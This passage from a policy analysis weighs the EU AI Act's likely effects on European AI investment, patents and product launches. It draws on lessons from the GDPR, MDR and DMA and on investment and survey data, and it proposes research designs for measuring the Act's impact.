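Postponing the rules doesn't necessarily solve a shortage of assessors. The EU extended the transition periods of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) several times because notified bodies, which assess devices, lacked capacity, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*. Then submissions fell in 2025 and the notified bodies laid off staff, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued*. Training a replacement takes 12 to 18 months. A notified body that hired AI specialists for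 the AI Act's original deadline of August 2027 now has to find them other work for a year, and may be slower to hire next time.

### Lessons from GDPR enforcement

Under the GDPR, a multinational deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it has its EU headquarters. This saves the company from answering to 27 authorities, but Johnson notes that it may lead companies to base themselves where they expect a weak regulator. The arrangement also gives a few countries most of the important cases. By September 2022, Luxembourg, Ireland and France had imposed more than 80% of all fines by value. Spain had issued the most fines, 496, but they totalled less money.

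The big cases were slow. Ireland opened an inquiry into Meta's data transfers to the United States in August 2020 and fined the company €1.2 billion in May 2023. Some authorities lost patience with the system. France's authority fined Google and Meta under national privacy rules, although both companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models by making the AI Office their only supervisor. A developer can't choose a more lenient regulator by moving from Paris to Dublin, and a small country doesn't have to enforce the rules against a company with far more lawyers than it has.

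The Commission also enforces the DMA centrally, with mixed results. It opened its first investigations in March 2024 and fined Apple and Meta 13 months later, which is quick by GDPR standards. But by April 2026, four of its seven cases were still open, including at least one against Alphabet opened in March 2024. A central regulator can still be slow, and if the AI Office has too few staff, no national authority can take over its cases. Central enforcement also gives a foreign government that wants weaker enforcement a single body to pressure.

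For most high-risk systems, the AI Act still relies on national authorities, but it has no lead authority like the GDPR's. If the French authority finds that the Irish firm's tool breaks the rules, it can restrict the tool in France without waiting for the Irish authority. Other countries must then follow unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months. This should prevent one national authority from holding up enforcement elsewhere. But authorities could also disagree about the same product, which would be a problem for small firms that chose to sell across Europe because the rules were supposed to be uniform.

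### Which predictions does this record support?

The best-supported prediction is that small providers of high-risk systems will bear a heavier burden than large ones, relative to their size. Evidence from the GDPR and MDR supports this, as do the Act's own cost estimates. Delays for products that need a notified body and uneven enforcement between countries are also reasonable predictions. American investors may hesitate at first and then return, as they partly did after the GDPR, though repeated changes to the Act's dates could prolong their hesitation.

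The effects of earlier EU digital rules can't be used to forecast a percentage fall in AI investment. The 26% drop in venture deals after the GDPR was relative to the United States, and the GDPR took effect on a single day and covered nearly every technology company. The AI Act's duties arrive in stages, and most AI companies will have few of them, so there is no real basis for applying the 26% figure to Europe's AI investment. The DMA's benefits for small firms can't offset the AI Act's costs in such a forecast either, because those benefits come from duties on the firms' largest rivals.

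Earlier rules are least helpful for predicting the effects of the AI Act's duties on systemic-risk models. None of these four laws required a handful of developers to look for catastrophic risks in products whose abilities they don't fully know before testing. The effect on European developers will depend on how many of them build such models, which the GDPR's record can't predict.

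## What has happened to AI investment and product launches in Europe?

AI investment in the EU has grown several times over since the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but it is still less than a tenth of American investment. American companies have launched many AI products late in Europe, though in the best-known cases no company named the AI Act as the reason. These facts do not show whether the Act has held back European AI, because most of its requirements do not yet apply.

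### Investment before and after the proposal

Two sets of figures go back to 2020, the last full year before the AI Act proposal. One covers venture capital and comes from the OECD's *A sharp increase in AI-related venture capitalist investments could transform global economies* and *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The other covers private investment more broadly and comes from two editions of Stanford University's annual AI survey, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* and the *AI Index Report 2026*.

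| | OECD, share of world total, 2020 | OECD, 2025 | AI Index, 2020 | AI Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 57% | 75% | $23.6 billion | $285.9 billion |
| China | 24% | 5% | $9.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| EU | 4% | 6% | $2.0 billion | about $15.0 billion |
| Britain | 3% | 5% | $1.9 billion | $5.9 billion |

The last EU figure is an estimate. It is Stanford HAI's $20.9 billion total for Europe, which almost certainly includes Britain, minus the British amount. It still includes a few countries outside the EU, such as Switzerland.

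The two sources differ on whether the gap has grown. In the OECD's figures, American AI firms received about 14 times as much investment as EU firms in 2020 and 12 times as much in 2025, a small change given the rounding. In Stanford's figures, the ratio rose from about 12 to 19. The OECD's database grew from 8,300 AI firms to more than 33,000 between the two reports, so its shares are safer to compare than its dollar amounts.

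Nearly all of the widening of the gap between American and European AI investment in Stanford's figures happened in 2025. Stanford's growth rates imply that Europe, including Britain, received about $19.5 billion in 2024 and the United States about $110 billion. The American total was 5.6 times the European one, slightly less than the sixfold gap in 2020. In 2025, American investment grew by 160% and European investment by 7%.

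The Act's first duties also began in 2025, so a critic could link them to Europe falling further behind the United States in AI investment. But OpenAI and Anthropic raised $53 billion between them that year in one funding round each, equal to 30% of the American increase. China, which has no AI Act, fell behind almost as fast as Europe, from about a twelfth of the American total to less than a twentieth. Its true position is probably better, because these figures exclude state funds, which invested an estimated $184 billion in Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

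Venture capital flows do not suggest that the Act scared off foreign investors, because the gap between what EU investors put into AI firms worldwide and what EU firms received has clearly narrowed. From 2012 to 2020, EU investors put in more than EU firms received. By 2025, OECD figures show EU firms receiving slightly more ($15.8 billion) than EU investors put in ($14.5 billion). The second figure leaves out deals whose investors the database could not place. If EU investors had the same share of those deals as of the rest, their total would be about $16.8 billion, and the EU would still have invested more than it received.

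### What Britain can and cannot show

Britain has an economy similar to those of its neighbours and no AI Act. In 2025 it had 172 newly funded AI companies, almost as many as Germany (92) and France (84) combined. But Britain was already ahead before the EU proposed the Act, attracting nearly as much AI investment as the entire EU.

Whether AI investment has grown faster in Britain or the EU depends on the period. By Stanford's figures, it roughly tripled in Britain between 2020 and 2025 and grew about sevenfold in the EU. Britain did better in the last year of that period. British investment was $4.5 billion in 2024, according to the previous edition of the AI Index, so it grew by about 30% in 2025, while investment in the rest of Europe did not grow. This comparison best supports the Act's critics, but it covers only one year, and a few deals can determine a single year's result. In the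 OECD's data, three deals worth $6.7 billion made up about half of Britain's total for 2025.

Britain also left the EU's single market at the start of 2021, less than four months before the Commission proposed the Act. Any later change could come from Brexit, the Act or both. A lasting British lead among start-ups with high-risk products would be better evidence of the Act's effect than industry-wide totals.

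### Models, computing and adoption

The gap between the United States and Europe is wider for leading models than for investment. Stanford HAI's AI Index, using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, one from France and one from Britain. The 2024 edition counted 21 from the EU in 2023, and the 2025 edition counted three from all of Europe in 2024. Most of that fall came before the Act's duties for model providers began in August 2025, and Britain, which is outside the EU, produced no more notable models than France.

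These counts are a rough guide because Epoch AI chooses models by hand, based on technical advances, historical importance or citations, and keeps revising the list. Mistral released several models in 2025, so the list leaves out some that companies use.

Europe also has much less computing power than the United States. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers it tracked and China 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else, including the EU, Britain, Japan and the Gulf states. The United States also has the most data centres, with 5,427 compared with around 525 each in Germany and Britain and 449 in China, according to Quartz. These counts are a poor measure of AI computing power, since China has far more of it than Germany.

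Europe comes closest to matching the United States in its use of AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier and about 8% in 2021. Official surveys late that year gave about 23% for Britain and 18% for the United States, though they used different questions and included smaller firms. Stanford HAI reports AI use at 88% of surveyed organisations worldwide, with the fastest growth in China and Europe. The levels aren't comparable across these surveys, but none of them suggests that European companies have stopped adopting AI. The figures are little evidence of how European developers are doing, because companies can adopt American products.

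### The LSE patent study

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a discussion paper from a research centre at the London School of Economics, is the most direct attempt to test the critics' claim. It uses data on 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office, about 102,000 of them for core AI methods such as neural networks.

In 2021, the year the Act was proposed, AI patent applications from the EU were 97.9% higher than their yearly average for 2016 to 2020. The increase was 78.6% for the United States and 102.3% for the rest of the world. The study also looked only at patents with applicants or inventors from more than one country, as a sign of quality. On that measure, EU growth still exceeded US growth, at 126.7% against 104.9%.

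This rules out a collapse in European AI patenting in 2021, but it doesn't show that the proposal helped. The comparison is between one year and the average of five earlier years, so a region that was already growing faster will show a larger increase even if its growth rate didn't change. Steady growth of 28% a year in the EU and 23% in the United States would produce increases of about 97% and 78%, almost exactly the reported figures.

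Tomić and Dragičević partly addressed this problem with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries that followed the same trend as the EU before the AI Act was proposed. Their "synthetic EU" for AI was 50% United States, 22% United Kingdom, 19% South Korea and 10% Switzerland. After the proposal, AI's share of patents in the real EU was 3.8 percentage points higher than in the synthetic one.

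To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers repeated the exercise for each of the 11 comparison countries, as if it had proposed the law. The EU's result ranked seventh out of 12 (p = 0.583), meaning that gaps of this kind appeared in more than half of the countries that had not proposed the law. The researchers say they can't make stronger claims with only one year of later data.

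Regulation explains about 2% of the gap between the EU and the United States in research spending as a share of GDP, according to the paper's statistical breakdown covering 33 countries from 2005 to 2023.

| Factor | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Industry composition | 48% |
| Public research spending | 34% |
| Venture capital | 12% |
| Market size and integration | 8% |
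| Strictness of regulation | 1.7% |

The regulation measure is an OECD index of general product-market rules, such as barriers to starting a business. It does not measure the AI Act, which became law after the period the data cover. The factors overlap, so their shares add up to 155%, and regulation's 1.7% is not a share of a 100% total. The margin of error for that 1.7% runs from −4.0% to 9.7%.

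The factors may also affect each other. If strict rules discourage venture capital or keep high-tech industries small, the calculation counts that harm under those two factors instead of under regulation. Public research spending is bound to look important because it is part of the total being explained. The result fits Bradford's view that capital and market structure matter most, but it can't show the Act's effects.

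Tomić and Dragičević also question whether European talent is leaving. Each year from 2018 to 2022, American inventors contributed to more AI patents owned by EU applicants than EU inventors did to those owned by American applicants. But the difference shrank from 47 patents to 22. The data also record where inventors live rather than where they come from, so a French researcher who has moved to California counts as American. Better evidence against a growing brain drain comes from Stanford HAI, which reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

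Patents are a poor measure of AI progress. Developers keep many training methods secret, and patent applications don't show whether anyone will buy the product. The EU also ranks lower on other measures. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) found that China leads in the number of AI patents and the United States in citations, while Europe is marginal in both. Any effect the Act had on companies in 2021 could only have come from their expectations of it, since its first duties were almost four years away.

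### What founders and investors say

In 2022, appliedAI and several AI industry associations surveyed 113 European start-ups and 15 venture capital firms about the draft Act. Half of the start-ups expected it to slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI or moving abroad. Eleven of the 15 investors expected European start-ups to become less competitive.

The survey's organisers represent companies that would have to comply, and founders who dislike the law had more reason to answer. Founders who consider moving may also never do so. The survey still shows that some investors were worried years before any duty applied, which complicates comparisons of the periods before and after.

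In a larger 2025 survey by the research firm Strand Partners, 68% of European businesses said they had trouble understanding their responsibilities under the Act. Amazon's cloud division paid for the survey, and Amazon is itself subject to the Act and would benefit from lighter rules. The finding is plausible because the standards and guidelines were late, but it does not measure lost investment.

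Researchers have also started to study particular industries. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) compared approvals of AI medical devices before and after the Act was announced. Medical devices are a sensible choice because approvals are easier to count than innovation. But the Medical Device Regulation, which has long delays of its own, began to apply a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so a change in approvals could come from either law.

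### Products that came late

If the Act is keeping AI out of Europe, the effect should appear in product launches sooner than in investment data. The table lists 11 well-known cases in which an AI product launched late in the EU, did not launch there or became unavailable.

| Product | First available elsewhere | Available in the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR: questions from the Irish authority |
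| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | No law named |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | GDPR: training on Europeans' posts |
| Google's AI Overviews in search | May 2024 | March 2025, in some countries | No law named |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | September 2024 | October 2024 | No law named |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU developers, as did the one for Llama 4 in April 2025 | "Unpredictable" regulation, mainly the GDPR |
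| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | DMA |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No law named |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | DMA |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026 | US export controls |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | June 2026, for selected partners | After US clearance in July 2026 | Request from the US government |

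The GDPR accounts for three cases, the DMA for two and the US government for two. In the other four, the company named no particular law. None of the companies named the AI Act when explaining the 11 cases.

The closest example of a launch withheld because of the AI Act is Meta's decision not to release its multimodal Llama models in the EU. In July 2024, Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", which could include the AI Act. Axios reported at the time that Meta's problem was with training on European data under the GDPR, not with the AI Act.

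Apple delayed its AI features on iPhones in the EU, saying the DMA might force it to open its systems to rivals in ways that would compromise security. The DMA's duties covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, and Apple offered the same features on Macs in the EU from the start. The AI Act doesn't distinguish between phones and computers, so it can't explain the difference. It is less clear whether the DMA required the delay, since Apple also wanted the law changed.

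Comparing the EU with Britain helps clarify some of the unexplained cases. OpenAI also held back Sora in Britain, where the AI Act doesn't apply, so the Act can't be the whole reason. Claude and Bard, however, launched in Britain at the same time as in the United States. Meta AI reached Britain in October 2024, five months before the EU, although British data protection law is still very close to the GDPR, so how regulators apply a law may matter as much as its text.

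The AI Act may still have influenced companies that did not mention it. Some users suspected that OpenAI delayed its voice mode because the Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education. A company's lawyers could also have wanted more time to study several laws at once. But the Act's bans took effect only in February 2025, and its duties for model providers that August, after most of these delays had started.

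The table of delays also leaves out every product that arrived on time. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 in the EU and the United States on the same day, 7 August 2025, five days after the duties for model providers took effect. The table is good evidence that the GDPR and the DMA have delayed some products, but a fair estimate of how common such delays are would need a full list of launches.

### Mistral, public computing and demand for alternatives

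Mistral warned that strict rules would hurt it, but it has had little trouble raising money since. In September 2025, a month after the Act's rules for AI models took effect, it announced a €1.7 billion funding round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. The round was equal to about an eighth of all AI venture capital in the EU that year.

The amount Mistral raised is small by American standards. OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025 was about 20 times as large, and more than double what all EU AI firms received in venture capital. ASML may also have invested for strategic reasons that a purely financial investor would not share. Mistral's success shows that companies like it can still raise money under the Act, but they might have raised more without it.

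The EU is spending public money to reduce the shortage of computing power. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to supercomputers. It also plans up to five much larger "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund to help build them.

Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. The five gigafactories would add about 3% to that if each of their chips matched one H100. Newer chips are faster, so the contribution should be higher, but world capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year. Google alone plans to invest $40 billion in Texas by 2027. It is also investing $6.4 billion in Germany between 2026 and 2029, so EU rules have not kept it from building there.

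This spending also makes the Act harder to evaluate. A subsidised start-up might grow despite its compliance costs, and researchers who looked only at its growth would conclude that the costs did not matter. Tomić and Dragičević could not separate the EU's AI regulation from its industrial policy for AI because the two had moved together so closely.

The American shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave European customers a reason to look for other suppliers. Virkkunen, who oversees the EU's "tech sovereignty" initiative, said Europe wanted to avoid "risky dependencies on single dominant suppliers", according to Axios.

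European developers may not be the ones who gain. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models, especially open-source ones, would be an attractive back-up for some uses. He also thought no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres and chips to worry the Trump administration. So far, the evidence that buyers are switching to Mistral or another European company is mostly statements of interest. New contracts and customers who stay after a trial would be better evidence.

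### Why no study can isolate the Act's effect yet

Until the high-risk duties start, researchers can study only companies' expectations of them. Those expectations changed gradually between the proposal in 2021 and the delay in 2026, so researchers have no single date for a before-and-after comparison, unlike with the GDPR. ChatGPT's release during that period also changed the whole AI market.

AI investment totals depend heavily on a few very large deals. Deals above $100 million made up 73% of the value of AI venture capital in 2025, and the five largest accounted for about a quarter. A single OpenAI funding round can change the investment gap between Europe and the US more than the Act plausibly could, so researchers should compare the number of deals as well as their total value.

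Better research would compare start-ups that the Act affects with similar ones that it doesn't, in both Europe and the US. For instance, makers of recruitment software will mostly have heavy obligations under the Act, while makers of marketing software will have very few. The deal numbers below are invented.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU recruitment software | 100 | 105 | +5% |
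| EU marketing software | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| US recruitment software | 200 | 230 | +15% |
| US marketing software | 200 | 240 | +20% |

Investment in recruitment software in the EU is 12.5% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as investment in marketing software (105 ÷ 120 = 0.875). In the US it is about 4% lower (230 ÷ 240 ≈ 0.958), which suggests that investors were losing interest in recruitment software anyway. Dividing 0.875 by 0.958 gives an EU-specific fall of about 9%. This method controls for Europe's general shortage of capital, because the shortage affects both kinds of software.

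The number of newly funded AI companies with high-risk products may be too small to show an effect quickly. Germany, France, Italy and Spain together had 247 newly funded AI companies in 2025. If 15% of them had high-risk products, that would be about 37 companies, and chance alone could easily move the count by six in either direction. A real fall of 10%, or about four companies, could not be detected in a single year. Researchers would need several years of data from the whole EU.

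Researchers would also need information that investment databases don't contain. Someone would have to classify each start-up under the Act without knowing how its fundraising went, since founders who failed to raise money may be quicker to blame the law. Records of rejected funding applications would help show whether investors turned a company down because of regulation. From December 2027, the EU's database of high-risk systems should show which companies entered these markets, but not which decided to stay out.

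The 2026 amendments allow an earlier test. If the high-risk duties were deterring investors, funding for recruitment software should have risen relative to funding for marketing software after the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. A rise would be fairly good evidence that the duties mattered. No change would be harder to interpret, because investors may have anticipated the delay, or a 16-month delay may matter little to them if they plan to hold a company for ten years.
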